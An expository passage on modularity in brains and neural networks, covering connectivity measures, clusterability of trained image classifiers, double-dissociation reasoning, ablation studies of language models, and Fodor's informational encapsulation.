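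The larger difficulty is that the proposal addresses a different question from Fodor's. He wanted to know, among other things, whether the visual system can use what a person believes, and that can't be determined from any value of Q. Colombo goes further and says that connectivity can help to discover what a module is specialized for. One of his examples is a finding that each area with distinct tissue has its own pattern of connections to other areas. Even if those patterns reveal a lot about function, they aren't modularity, because an area can have a unique set of connections without belonging to any densely connected group.

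Stanley and De Brigard (2016), in *Modularity in network neuroscience and neural reuse*, apply the network sense to a different dispute. Their commentary in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* responds to a book by Michael Anderson, whose theory of neural reuse seems to conflict with a modular brain. They argue that network science algorithms can identify specialized subsystems whose parts work together, and that such modules are consistent with reuse. A region could work with one group of partners during reading and another during drawing, and each group could be a module while it lasted. Stanley, Gessell and De Brigard (2019), in *Network modularity as a foundation for neural reuse*, add that the evidence Anderson cites is not enough to support the basic principles of his theory, and that network methods are a better way to test it.

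### Groups in trained artificial networks

An artificial network can be treated as a graph, with units as nodes and weights as edges. In a simple network, a layer is not a module in the network sense, because its units connect only to units in other layers, so any densely connected group has to include units from more than one layer.

In *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021) searched for such groups in image classifiers. They treated each unit as a node and measured the strength of each connection by the absolute value of its weight, so a weight of −2 counts as stronger than a weight of 1. For convolutional networks, the nodes were *channels*, sets of units that respond to the same feature at different places in the image.

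They used the *normalized cut*, or n-cut, instead of Q. For each group, they divided the total strength of the edges leaving the group by the total degree of its nodes, then added up the results. In the two triangles, one edge leaves each group and each group's degrees sum to 7, so the n-cut is 1/7 + 1/7 ≈ 0.29. A lower n-cut means clearer groups. Dividing the n-cut by the number of groups gives roughly the share of a typical group's connection strength that leaves the group.

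Any network with uneven weights will split into groups to some extent. To allow for this, Filan and colleagues compared each trained network with at least 50 copies whose weights they had shuffled within each layer. A network is *relatively* clusterable if it has a lower n-cut than its shuffled copies. They also tested the effect of *pruning*, which here removed the weakest 90% of connections, and *dropout*, which switches off random units during training. All the scores below are for networks divided into 12 groups, and the first four networks learned to recognise handwritten digits.

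| Network | n-cut after training | Average n-cut of shuffled copies |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 10.02 | 10.17 |
| Fully connected, pruned | 8.88 | 9.18 |
| Fully connected, pruned, with dropout | 8.35 | 9.25 |
| Small convolutional, pruned | 10.46 | 10.03 |
| VGG-16, trained on a large photo collection | 7.80 | 8.21 |
| ResNet-50, trained on the same photos | 4.13 | 4.19 |
| Inception-V3, trained on the same photos | 2.91 | 2.94 |

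Most of the trained networks in the table have clearer groups than their shuffled copies, but the differences are small. In the pruned, fully connected network with dropout, about 70% of a typical group's connection strength is in connections that leave the group, compared with 77% after shuffling. For ResNet-50, the gap is about half a percentage point. That gap is statistically reliable because the shuffled copies barely differ from each other, but it is too small to help anyone divide the network into separate parts. Inception-V3 has by far the clearest groups, and Filan and colleagues think this is probably because its designers built it from modules. An earlier version of the work, *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), describes the networks as "still rather monolithic in an absolute sense".

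The results also depend on the settings. When Filan and colleagues divided the networks into two groups instead of 12, none of the pruned, fully connected networks was more clusterable than all of its shuffled copies. A penalty on the size of the weights often made networks less clusterable than their shuffled copies, sometimes much less.

Still, the groups seem to be related to learning. Filan and colleagues trained networks on images of random noise with random labels. With 60,000 images, the networks couldn't learn the labels and were no more clusterable than their shuffled copies. With 3,000 images, networks trained without dropout memorised all the labels, and each was more clusterable than its shuffled copies. So the training procedure doesn't automatically produce groups, even with pruning.

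Another test used pictures of two digits side by side. A network that had to add the digits (keeping only the last digit of the sum) could process each half separately and combine the results at the end. After pruning, these networks scored 0.72 better on average than their shuffled copies, compared with 0.11 for networks that saw two examples of the same digit and only had to name it. But when Filan and colleagues mixed two unrelated kinds of image in one dataset, the networks did not form clearer groups than networks trained on either kind alone. Clearer groups would be expected if each kind had its own region.

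Researchers can also create groups on purpose. Before training, Filan and colleagues gave each hidden unit one of ten random tags, then weakened the connections between units with different tags and strengthened the rest. After training and pruning, the n-cut for networks trained on digits was 5.75 instead of 8.88, with no loss of accuracy. The method worked much less well for convolutional networks. Because the tags were random, the digits had no influence on which units started out together, and dense connections alone are no reason to think each group has a job a person would recognise.

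Filan and colleagues conclude only that their results give hope that networks are "in some sense modular", and leave open whether the same is true outside image classification. The networks were small by current standards. VGG-16 has about 138 million weights, while large language models have billions and a different design, so these results from 2021 are weak evidence about them.

### Objections to counting connections

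The Safety Camp team used Q but listed several reasons to distrust it. They had assumed that papers on modern networks also used it, until a researcher who had written some of those papers commented that he used a different graph measure. The team's objections apply to both measures, because both require turning a neural network into a graph.

They object mainly that there are many ways to do this and none seemed to them uniquely justified. An edge could represent the size of a weight, some overall measure of a block of weights, or the correlation between two units' activity. Even the size of a weight is partly arbitrary. Suppose a unit receives input from group A with a weight of 1 and sends its output to group B with a weight of 1, so it seems to belong equally to both. If the unit replaces negative totals with zero, an engineer can multiply the incoming weight by 10 and divide the outgoing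 weight by 10 without changing what the network does. In the graph, the unit's connection to A is now 100 times as strong as its connection to B. When Filan and colleagues trained networks to have low n-cuts, they guarded against this by rescaling every unit's incoming weights to a standard size.

The team next objects that two connections can cancel. Say a unit in group A sends the same signal, with a weight of 1, to two units in group B. If the next unit adds the output of one and subtracts the output of the other, the result is always zero. The graph shows two strong edges from A to B, yet the signal has no effect on later units. Later units can also amplify a signal from a very weak connection until it determines the network's output. The total strength of the connections between two groups is therefore an unreliable guide to how much they communicate.

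The team suspected that a better measure would be based on information, and considered *mutual information*, which is how much observing one part reveals about the activity of another. But they pointed out that this can be misleading when two parts receive the same input. Suppose a network sees one of eight equally common pictures, and two unconnected parts each respond differently to every picture. Observing one part reveals which picture the network saw, and therefore exactly what the other part is doing. The mutual information is three bits, the maximum for eight pictures, even though the parts never communicate and may be doing completely different jobs. Correlations between brain regions can be misleading for the same reason when two regions respond to the same sight or sound.

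In an ordinary artificial network, the picture determines the activity of every unit, so holding the picture constant and measuring the information the parts still share does not fix this. The result would be zero for every pair of parts, connected or not. To find out whether one part affects another, a researcher would have to interfere with the first and see whether the second changes.

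## Processes that can be impaired separately

Functional dissociability means that one process can be impaired with little or no effect on others. Researchers test for this, too, by interfering with one part of a system and observing the rest. In people, they mostly have to rely on damage from strokes, injuries and operations, but in an artificial network they can choose which part to remove or silence to see what fails, a method called *ablation*.

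Writers often substitute two weaker claims for dissociability. The weaker of the two is that a part responds to a task. A brain region might become active whenever someone sees a face only because faces are interesting and the region controls alertness. The other claim, functional specialization, is that the part contributes to the task, and contributes more to it than to other tasks. Suppose that losing a region lowers people's scores by 40 points on a test with faces and by 25 on a test with tools. The region is specialized for faces, but a surgeon couldn't remove it without also impairing other visual abilities. Recognizing faces and recognizing tools are dissociable only if some kind of damage causes a large loss on one test and almost none on the other.

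### Single and double dissociations

Here are some invented scores, out of 100, for four people with brain damage.

| Person | Recognising faces | Recognising tools |
|---|---|---|
| Average healthy adult | 95 | 95 |
| Anna | 50 | 94 |
| Ben | 93 | 55 |
| Carla | 80 | 90 |
| David | 40 | 20 |

Anna's scores are a *single dissociation*, since she has lost much of one ability and kept the other. Her injury may have hit a component for faces, or it may have damaged her vision more generally. Faces look more alike than tools do, so recognising them may be harder, and any damage to vision might affect the harder task first. The equal scores of healthy adults don't rule out the second explanation, because healthy adults may have capacity to spare on both tests.

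Karl Lashley found in 1930 that destroying more than 15% of a rat's cortex, in any part, seriously disturbed its ability to run a complex maze. The same rats kept their habit of running a simpler maze after damage to as much as half of the cortex. One ability was impaired without the other, but this does not show that rats have a separate component for each.

Davies (2010), in *Double Dissociation*, traces the usual remedy to the psychologist Hans-Lukas Teuber, who in 1955 asked for a second patient with damage in another place and the opposite pattern of impairment. Ben is such a patient, and he and Anna together form a *double dissociation*. If faces were merely the harder task, Ben should have lost them before tools.

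Like Anna and Ben, Carla does worse with faces and David does worse with tools. But Carla beats David on both tests, so he may just have more of the same damage. Suppose both scores depend on a single quantity *r*, perhaps the amount of healthy visual cortex, and that more of it never lowers a score. Mild damage might lower the face score first, and severe damage might make the tool score collapse. Differences in *r* could then explain Carla's and David's scores. They can't explain Anna's and Ben's, because Ben's higher face score would mean that he has more *r* than Anna, and Anna's higher tool score would mean that she has more than Ben.

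### From patients to components

Memory research provides a real example. After surgery on both temporal lobes, a man known as HM could no longer commit new events to long-term memory, although his short-term memory was largely intact. Davies points out that this fits a model in which information must pass through short-term memory to reach long-term memory, so that long-term memory needs everything short-term memory needs and more. In 1970, Tim Shallice and Elizabeth Warrington described a man, KF, who could hold very few spoken digits in mind but whose long-term learning was normal. The one-route model can't easily explain KF, and the two cases together suggested that memory has components that can fail separately.

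Davies sets out the assumptions behind this inference, which are that the mind consists of somewhat independent components, that damage can remove components but not create new ones, and that healthy people all have the same components. The first assumption is close to the conclusion that the brain is modular, which is a problem for anyone who cites dissociations as proof of that conclusion. Davies answers that nobody should treat them as proof. Separate components are one possible explanation of a double dissociation, and researchers should accept it only if it is better than the alternatives. Teuber had called double dissociation "what is needed for conclusive proof", but by 1968 Lawrence Weiskrantz had written that the conclusion doesn't follow with logical certainty.

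Two of the assumptions are easier to handle in an artificial network. If its weights stay fixed after an ablation, the network can't form new components. A researcher can also train several copies and check whether they all have the same components. Whether the network has components at all is still an open question.

### Plaut's reading network

Some people with deep dyslexia, a reading disorder in which a person may read "forest" as "tree", have much more trouble with abstract words, such as "fate", than with concrete ones, such as "tree". One patient, CAV, had the reverse problem, reading 55% of abstract words correctly and doing worse on concrete ones. The standard inference would be that each kind of word has its own component. In *Double dissociation without modularity* (1995), the psychologist David Plaut explored an alternative explanation by damaging a network that could read both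 kinds of word.

Plaut's network had no such components. It learned to turn a word's spelling into a set of features that made up its meaning, and concrete words had more features than abstract ones. Feed-forward connections carried information from spelling to meaning, and recurrent connections, which form loops, let the units for meaning correct one another. *Commentary on Thomas*, by McClelland and Lupyan, explains that the loops help more when a word has many features, because the features that are already active can help activate the rest. If the units for barking and fur are active, for example, the loops can activate the unit for a tail. Concrete words therefore benefited more from the loops and depended less on the feed-forward connections. When Plaut damaged the feed-forward connections, the network had more trouble with abstract words, and when he damaged the loops, it had more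 trouble with concrete words.

A double dissociation can therefore appear in a network that reads abstract and concrete words through the same two pathways. The dissociation did reflect a real difference between the pathways, because one got from spelling to meaning and the other cleaned up the meaning. But a researcher who knew only the patients' scores would have guessed that one pathway handled abstract words and the other concrete words. Someone who then tried to remove the network's knowledge of concrete words by cutting the clean-up loops would also have damaged its reading of abstract words.

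The effects of the damage also varied by chance. In Plaut's network, random damage to either pathway sometimes produced the deficit that was more typical of the other. In *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much*, Juola and Plunkett (2000) damaged a network with a single route and mechanism. It still produced apparent double dissociations, which they attribute to the tails of an ordinary bell curve. Suppose that damage lowers two abilities equally on average, and that the difference between the two scores follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points. Out of 1,000 damaged networks, about 23 will be more than 20 points worse at the first task and about 23 more than 20 points worse at the second. Researchers who write up only the striking cases will report many double dissociations, which is a good reason to look at every damaged network or patient, not only the extreme ones.

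### Lesions in connected systems

Damage to one area can also stop another from working. In a hypothetical brain, area P recognises faces and area Q recognises tools. Area X does neither, but P stops working without a steady signal from X. Destroying X abolishes face recognition but spares tool recognition, and destroying Q does the reverse. A researcher who relies on this perfect double dissociation will wrongly conclude that X recognises faces.

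In *On imputing function to structure from the behavioural effects of brain lesions*, Young, Hilgetag and Scannell (2000) argued that this kind of mistake is common. They simulated damage to a network connecting the cortex and the thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain, and tracked how activity fell elsewhere. They then applied each of the usual rules for inferring what an area does from the effects of losing it. Every rule, including double dissociation, "readily misattributed function to structure".

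In 1966, James Sprague removed the visual cortex on one side of cats' brains, and the cats stopped turning toward things on the opposite side. When he then destroyed part of the midbrain on the intact side of the brain, they began to turn toward them again. The usual explanation is that the two halves of the midbrain inhibit each other, so the first operation left one half too weak and the second removed the half that was inhibiting it. If a second injury can restore an ability, the first can't have destroyed everything needed for it. Young, Hilgetag and Scannell built models that reproduced such paradoxical effects in the control of orienting, and concluded that single and double dissociations don't reliably show which structure does what. They proposed other methods of inferring function from lesions.

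Neuropsychologists have a partial reply. Max Coltheart, a founder of cognitive neuropsychology, wrote in 2001 that the field "is about the mind, while neuropsychology is about the brain". On this view, the imaginary patients with damage to X and Q still show that recognising faces and recognising tools can fail separately, even if the researcher has put one of these abilities in the wrong area. This is a fair defence of the research on patients, but it is less helpful for AI, because a developer who wants to edit a skill has to know which units to edit, and Coltheart's reply does not defend inferences about location.

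Shallice, Glasspool and Houghton (1995) had already tried to answer the worry about networks like Plaut's. They accepted that connectionist models, which are networks of simple units, are less rigidly modular than older theories, but denied that damage would therefore reveal little about them. They discussed models of two parts of the spelling process in which the boundaries between modules blur. Chater is more sceptical and thinks that double dissociation, as an abstract principle, can't reliably uncover the structure of the mind. He thinks each piece of evidence from patients has to be judged on its merits, alongside experiments and simulations.

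His position and Davies's are closer than their tones suggest, because neither treats a double dissociation as decisive. It rules out some explanations, such as a single shared resource, but not others. Choosing among the remaining explanations requires knowing how the system is connected and what each part computes. This information is scarce for brains and much easier to obtain for artificial networks.

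### Scattered and overlapping parts

Two processes can be doubly dissociable even if they share most of their parts. Write *A* for the set of parts that one process needs and *B* for the set that the other needs, and suppose that losing any needed part stops the process. Damage can stop each process without the other if

$$A\not\subseteq B\quad\text{and}\quad B\not\subseteq A$$

A double dissociation requires each process to need at least one part that the other does not. Two processes that each need nine parts could share eight of them. Losing any of the shared parts would stop both processes, while losing either of the other two would stop only one. A double dissociation can therefore show that two processes are not identical without showing that they are mostly separate.

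The parts don't have to be close together either. In the alternating row of eight cells described earlier, a stroke that kills neighbouring cells would damage both groups, while a poison that affects only one type of cell could stop one group and spare the other. The groups are dissociable in both cases, but we couldn't learn this from the stroke.

This distinction was central to a dispute in 2010. Michael Anderson claimed that massive neural reuse was inconsistent with Peter Carruthers's theory that the mind is made entirely of modules. Anderson read those modules as anatomical, so evidence that one region is used in many tasks counted against them. Ritchie and Carruthers (2010) replied in a commentary that this was a mistake, because Carruthers had defined his modules by function, without requiring strong localization. They argued that his theory was consistent with the forms of reuse that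 Anderson's data supported, and inconsistent only with a stronger form that Anderson also seemed to favour.

Shared regions don't refute modules of this kind. But the more parts two modules share, the fewer places there are where someone could change one module and be confident of not affecting the other. If every process used every part, and processes differed only in how the parts worked together, losing a part would never affect just one process.

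### Weight masks

Ablation requires a guess about what to remove. Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, introduced a method that searches for the relevant weights instead. They froze a trained network's weights and gave each weight a switch. Then they trained the switches on one subtask, with a penalty for leaving them on, so that the network kept doing the subtask with as few weights as possible. The resulting pattern of switches is called a *mask*. Comparing the masks for two subtasks shows which weights both subtasks use.

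In one test, a network had to add two separate pairs of numbers. It mostly learned addition twice, with different weights for each pair, whereas an engineer would write one routine and reuse it. In image classifiers, researchers trained masks on every class except one. Accuracy fell sharply on the missing class and much less on the others, so recognizing a class depended partly on weights that the other classes could do without.

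Those results support dissociability but count against some of the uses people want to make of it. The two adders can fail separately because they are duplicates. A researcher who understands one still has to study the other, and a programmer who fixes an error in one hasn't fixed it in the other.

Training the switches is itself a kind of training, so this method can find a subnetwork that is able to do a task even if the original network did the task another way. Other researchers found around the same time that a good mask can make even a network with random weights perform well above chance. Most recent studies of language models have gone back to removing units and measuring the damage.

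### A language network in language models

Neuroscientists find the human language network with a *localizer*, a short experiment that contrasts two kinds of material. People read sentences and then lists of made-up words, and the regions that respond more to the sentences count as the network. In *The LLM Language Network* (2024), AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues applied the same test to large language models. They gave each model 240 sentences of 12 words and 240 strings of 12 made-up words, and ranked its units by how reliably they responded more to the sentences. A unit is one of the numbers that each block of the model passes to the next. LLaMA-3-8B has 32 blocks with 4,096 units each, or 131,072 in total, so the top 1% is about 1,310 units and the top 0.125% is about 164.

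AlKhamissi and colleagues then silenced the top-ranked units in ten models and tested the models on three collections of language tasks. As a control, they silenced the same number of units, picked at random from the rest, three times per model. The table gives the average score for five of the models.

| Model | Intact | Top 0.125% of language units removed | Top 1% of language units removed | Random 1% removed |
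|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 71.0 | 68.9 | 58.0 | 68.8 |
| Gemma-2B | 69.7 | 45.4 | 38.2 | 60.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 76.0 | 64.3 | 45.1 | 74.9 |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 75.8 | 69.3 | 36.9 | 72.9 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 77.1 | 75.4 | 55.9 | 76.1 |

Models that had correctly completed "The quick brown fox" produced gibberish after losing 1% of their language units. On one of the three collections, which tests whether a model prefers a grammatical sentence to an ungrammatical one, Gemma-2B fell from 81% to 52%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Random damage usually did little, although it lowered Gemma-2B's score by nine points on average. The size of the effect also varied widely between models. Losing the top 0.125% lowered Gemma-2B's score by 24 points and LLaMA-3.1-8B's by less than two.

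The random control rules out that losing any 1% of a model would have the same effect, but these units could still be important for everything. To test that, a researcher has to measure what the damage spares, as Teuber did when he asked whether touch survived an injury that impaired vision. Petersen (2025), writing for the university EPFL, quoted Martin Schrimpf, one of the researchers, as saying that the damaged models could "probably still work well on everything else", but that the team hadn't tested this. The paper itself gives much less reason to expect that. It describes the brain's networks for reasoning and social thought as robustly dissociable from language, but states that this dissociation "is not evident in LLMs". A person with severe language problems can still do written sums, whereas these models receive all their input as words, so a model that can't understand its input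 can't do any task.

The team also looked for units that support reasoning, by contrasting hard sums with easy ones, and social thought, by contrasting stories about false beliefs with stories about outdated photographs. Removing the top 1% of units had the expected effect in only three of ten models for reasoning and four of ten for social thought. *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (Jamaa et al., 2025) repeated the search in 11 language models and 5 models that also handle images, and added a second control, the units that were least active during the task. Removing those sometimes did more harm than removing the most active ones, and the mathematics units often mattered more for social reasoning than the social units did, so a unit's response to a task was a poor guide to what would fail without it.

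Studies of grammar have had clearer results. *On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs* (2025) compares removing the key neurons for each part of speech in Llama-3 with removing random ones. Removing the key neurons for verbs changed the part of speech in 46.3% of cases, against 4.5% for random neurons. For adjectives, the figures were 59.2% and 4.1%. This is good evidence that the neurons matter for their own category, but a dissociation would also require that removing the verb neurons leave nouns and adjectives mostly unaffected. In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues looked for the units behind 67 features of English grammar in seven models. They found that different kinds of agreement, such as between subject and verb, share units, so features that a grammar book lists separately need not be separable processes in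 a model.

### Testing what the damage spares

The most thorough test so far measures both what is impaired and what is spared. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) tested six models on 46 tasks in four domains: language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. The models had 24 to 123 billion weights and were all released in 2024 or early 2025.

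They chose neurons by estimated effect instead of by response. Each problem came in two versions with different answers, such as "The keys on the table…", which needs "are", and "The key on the table…", which needs "is". For each neuron they calculated

$$\text{score}=(z_{\text{original}}-z_{\text{alternative}})\times g$$

where *z* is the neuron's activity and *g* is how strongly the model's preference for the right answer depends on it. If a neuron's activity is 3 for "keys" and 1 for "key", and each unit of activity adds 0.2 to the preference for "are", its score is 0.4. A neuron that notices the plural but has no influence on the verb scores zero.

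For each task, Han and colleagues selected the top 0.1% of neurons, between 1,311 and 2,523 depending on the model. They then gave the model a different task and replaced those neurons' activity with what it would have been on the alternative version of the problem. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 percentage points when the two tasks came from the same domain and 2.5 when they came from different domains.

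| Domain | Own neurons changed, other tasks in the domain | Own neurons changed, tasks in other domains | Other domains' neurons changed, tasks in this domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | −20.4 | −0.5 | −0.4 |
| Formal reasoning | −32.0 | −3.0 | −1.9 |
| Physical reasoning | −16.0 | −4.1 | −4.2 |
| Social reasoning | −7.9 | −2.0 | −3.7 |

Language and the other three domains form a strong double dissociation. The comparison is stricter than one with random neurons, because the neurons from other domains are known to matter for something. The evidence is weakest for social reasoning, where the difference was not statistically significant. Neurons for all four domains were concentrated in the same middle and late layers rather than in separate parts of the model, with additional language neurons in the early layers.

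The neuron lists for two tasks from different domains overlapped by 3.0% on average, measured as the number of neurons on both lists divided by the number on at least one. This means that roughly 6% of each task's neurons were also on the other task's list, whereas two random lists of this size would share about 0.1%. For two tasks from the same domain, the average overlap was about 23%.

Han and colleagues present the result as evidence that models develop the same modular organisation as brains. It seems to contradict AlKhamissi and colleagues' finding that damage to language left nothing else working, but the two teams disrupted language in different ways. Most of Han's language tasks test grammar, and a model that receives the wrong signal about singular and plural can still understand a question about falling objects. AlKhamissi and colleagues silenced 1% of the numbers that pass between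 blocks, which stops the model from understanding the sentence at all. Grammar may well be dissociable from reasoning in these models even if understanding language isn't.

The size of the loss also depends on the kind of damage. Replacing a neuron's activity with its value for a different problem removes information and also adds wrong information, which pushes the model toward the wrong answer. In one of the six models, Qwen2.5-32B, Han and colleagues also tried setting the neurons to zero, which is closer to removing them. The losses within a domain shrank from 19.6 to 8.5 points for language, from 32.9 to 6.2 for formal reasoning, from 14.9 to 3.7 for physical reasoning and from 5.6 to 1.5 for social reasoning. These losses were still larger than those in other domains, but the model kept most of each skill.

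Disrupting more neurons does more damage, but less selectively. In the same model, again with replaced activity, disrupting the top 0.05% of neurons lowered performance by 15.0 points within a domain and 1.2 points in other domains. Disrupting the top 5% lowered it by 43.0 and 16.6 points. A developer who wanted to remove a skill completely, not just weaken it, would have to accept considerable damage in other domains.

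## Components with restricted access to information

An informationally encapsulated component has to work without information held elsewhere in the system. Damage can reveal which parts a process needs, but not what information the process uses while it runs. For example, a man with a brain injury might lose only the ability to recognise faces, even if he had always relied on everything he knew about his friends to recognise them.

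The usual example is the Müller-Lyer illusion. Two lines have the same length, but one ends in ordinary arrowheads and the other in reversed arrowheads, whose strokes fan outward. The second line looks longer, even to someone who has measured both and believes they are equal. The part of her visual system that estimates length apparently can't use that belief.

In *The Modularity of Mind* (1983), Fodor described encapsulation as perhaps the most important aspect of modularity. In his 1985 summary, *Precis of The Modularity of Mind*, he called it essential and compared a module to a special-purpose computer with its own database. The module can use only that database and its current input, and it lacks access to at least some information that other mental processes can use. Without that last condition, a thermostat would count as encapsulated, even though there is no other information for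 it to be cut off from.

A component with restricted access to information can still use a large database. On Fodor's account, the system that works out the structure of a spoken sentence uses a grammar, a vocabulary and the sounds reaching the ear, but it can't use what the listener knows about the speaker's character.

Reflexes are similarly cut off from what a person believes. If an old friend jabs a finger toward your eye, you blink even if you are sure he would never touch it. Fodor thought that perception resembles reflexes in this respect but, unlike them, involves inference. A small object nearby and a large one far away can cast the same image on the retina, so vision has to add information to what the eye receives. It might use some or all of what a person knows. The illusion is limited evidence that it doesn't use all of it, because it shows only that one belief fails to affect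 one estimate of length.

### Fodor's nine features

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists and explains the nine features that Fodor associated with modules.

| Feature | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Domain specificity | The system takes a narrow range of inputs, such as faces. |
| Mandatory operation | It runs whenever suitable input arrives. English speakers can't hear English as mere noise. |
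| Limited central accessibility | A person has no conscious access to its intermediate steps. |
| Fast processing | It takes about half a second or less. |
| Informational encapsulation | It can't use information held elsewhere. |
| Shallow outputs | Its results are cheap to compute and fairly general, such as "dog" but not "proton". |
| Fixed neural architecture | It runs in particular circuits of the brain. |
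| Characteristic breakdowns | Damage to it causes specific, recognisable disorders. |
| Characteristic development | It appears in children at typical ages and in a typical order. |

Encapsulation helps explain several of the other features. A system that uses less information can finish sooner and with less computation, and a system that has no access to a person's wishes will run whether or not she wants it to. None of the nine features concerns how densely a module's parts connect, which is what Q measures.

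### Properties that resemble encapsulation

The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science distinguishes *domain specificity*, which restricts the inputs a component takes, from encapsulation, which restricts the information it can use to process them. A component that responds only to faces is domain specific, but if it also uses the guest list to recognise people at a party, it isn't encapsulated. A program that checks whether a conclusion follows from its premises could accept arguments about any subject and still be encapsulated, because it uses only the argument and its own rules of logic.

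*Inaccessibility* concerns information flowing out of a component. Understanding speech probably takes many steps, involving sounds, words and grammar, but a listener is aware only of the resulting meaning. Such a process could be inaccessible and still draw on everything the listener knows. Researchers can record every number inside a component of an artificial network, so nothing in it is inaccessible to them, but the rest of the network receives only the component's output.

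*Cognitive impenetrability* means that a person's beliefs and desires can't directly influence a process. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, encapsulation implies impenetrability but not the other way round, because an impenetrable process might still use information from another sense. In the McGurk effect, people watch a video of someone saying "ga" while the soundtrack plays "ba", and they hear "da". Hearing speech therefore uses visual information.

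Seeing a speaker's lips can change what people hear. This looks like a failure of encapsulation, unless speech perception is a single system that takes both sound and sight as input. Such a system may still be cut off from all other information. Whether a system is encapsulated therefore depends on where one draws its boundary, but redrawing the boundary isn't always plausible. People who see one flash while hearing two beeps report two flashes, and nobody has a good candidate for a specialised system that handles both flashes and beeps.

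### The dispute over vision

Fodor set three conditions that an experiment must meet to count as evidence against encapsulation. The information must come from outside the module's own database. The effect must occur in perception, not in a later judgement. The system affected must be the one that normally does the job, not a backup for poor conditions. In 1985 he knew of very little evidence that met all three.

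Later experiments have often failed to separate perception from judgement. In one, people who threw a heavy ball at a target gave larger estimates of its distance than people who threw a light ball. The psychologists Chaz Firestone and Brian Scholl pointed out that the first group may have judged the target to be farther away because it was harder to hit. The effect disappeared in a follow-up study when researchers told people to go only by how far away the target looked.

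Speech is a harder case for encapsulation. When a cough replaces the first sound of the second word in "The *eel is on the orange", listeners hear "peel", but they hear "wheel" if the sentence ends in "axle" instead. They must be using the rest of the sentence, although a defender of encapsulation can say that they use it only to guess the missing sound after speech processing has finished.

The illusion also varies between cultures, and some hunter-gatherers in the Kalahari are nearly immune to it. Years of experience may therefore shape how people see the lines, even if a belief can't immediately change it. Encapsulation restricts the information a process can use while it runs, not the information that shaped it. In an artificial network, the whole network usually helps to shape each component's weights during training, but a component could still be encapsulated once the weights are fixed.

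The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents the case against encapsulated vision as weaker than critics claim, while the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes the dispute as ongoing. Encapsulation is therefore a serious hypothesis but not an established fact, even for vision, which is the best candidate.

### Why Fodor thought reasoning was not modular

Fodor's modules are mainly systems for perception and language. He contrasted them with *central systems*, which decide what to believe and what to do, and he argued that central systems are not modular. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out the argument in steps, roughly as follows:

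1. Central systems decide what a person believes.
2. Deciding what to believe is isotropic and Quinean.
3. No encapsulated system can carry out an isotropic and Quinean process.
4. So no encapsulated system can decide what a person believes.
5. Modular systems are encapsulated.
6. So deciding what to believe is not modular, and neither are central systems.

A process is *isotropic* if anything a person knows might be relevant to it. Fodor's example is that botany could in principle constrain astronomy. Physics did bear on biology in this way in the nineteenth century, when physicists' estimates of the sun's age seemed to leave too little time for evolution.

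A process is *Quinean*, after the philosopher W. V. Quine, if the support for one belief depends on the whole set of beliefs. Suppose a bicycle is missing from a locked shed. "My sister borrowed it" and "a thief picked the lock and relocked it" both explain the evidence, but the first fits more simply with everything else the owner believes. A system needs access to many of those other beliefs to compare the explanations this way.

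An encapsulated system almost certainly couldn't do this. Fodor's claim that ordinary thinking has these properties is weaker, because he supports it by analogy with science. Science is the work of thousands of people over decades, while someone deciding whether to take an umbrella doesn't survey all her beliefs. But the argument requires only that reasoning draw on a wide and unpredictable range of information, which seems right. Reasoning could still include some encapsulated steps. For example, a woman planning a budget may use everything she knows about her family, but multiply 12 by 30 without using any of it.

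Fodor, the most influential theorist of mental modules, argued that perception and language are modular but reasoning is not. This is awkward for the Safety Camp team's hope that an agent's goals might have their own submodule, separate from its picture of the world and its strategies. In a person, Fodor's central systems would handle all three. Han and colleagues' evidence that reasoning skills can fail separately in language models doesn't conflict with his argument, because a skill could depend on its own neurons and still use information from anywhere in the system.

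### Carruthers's weaker encapsulation

Carruthers, who thinks that the whole mind consists of modules, avoids Fodor's conclusion by denying that modules must be encapsulated in Fodor's sense. He distinguishes *narrow-scope* encapsulation, in which a system can't use any outside information, from *wide-scope* encapsulation, in which it can't use all of it. An auditor who has only the papers on her desk is encapsulated in the narrow sense, while an auditor who can open all but one of the company's files is encapsulated only in the wide sense. A reasoning system could easily resemble the second auditor, so Fodor's argument doesn't rule out modules of this kind.

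This weaker notion of encapsulation is much less useful. Systems like the second auditor are unencapsulated by Fodor's standard, so his conclusion about his own kind of module still stands. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, citing Dustin Stokes and Vincent Bergeron, adds that hypotheses about modules in the weaker sense are less able to explain why damage can impair one system and spare others. The weaker notion is also of little use for prediction, because a colleague who knows only that one file is closed to the auditor can predict almost nothing about what she will write in her report.

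Carruthers also argues that minds must have at least wide-scope encapsulation, because no process has time to search through everything a person knows. Richard Samuels replied that a lack of time shows only that a process doesn't use all the information, not that any of it is inaccessible. For example, two people might answer a question by reading the same three books, one in a large library and the other in a prison cell with no other books. If the next question requires a different book, only the person in the library can get it.

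### Structure and isolation

Fodor connected encapsulation to two other properties, in passages that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes. In one, he suggests that "neuroarchitecture is often a concomitant of constraints on information flow", meaning that where a brain restricts information, it often has a distinct physical structure as well. Where every process can use nearly all the data, he would expect the tissue to be more or less interchangeable, so he expected little from a neuropsychology of thought. He introduces the claim with "if, as seems plausible", so it is a conjecture about brains, where signals have to travel along fibres. In an artificial network, an engineer can cut off information by setting a weight to zero, without moving anything.

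In the other passage, which is about scientific method, Fodor writes that science needs fairly simple subsystems "which behave, in isolation, in something like the way that they behave in situ". He says that modules meet this condition and that global systems such as reasoning do not.

This claim is the closest his theory comes to decomposability, and encapsulation gives a good reason to believe it. If a module uses only its input and its own database, a researcher who supplies the same input will get the same output, whatever the rest of the mind contains. She can study how people judge the length of lines without knowing their political beliefs. If the system could use any belief, she would have to know or control all of them. This reasoning covers only what a module needs to work, so it doesn't show what other systems need from the module.

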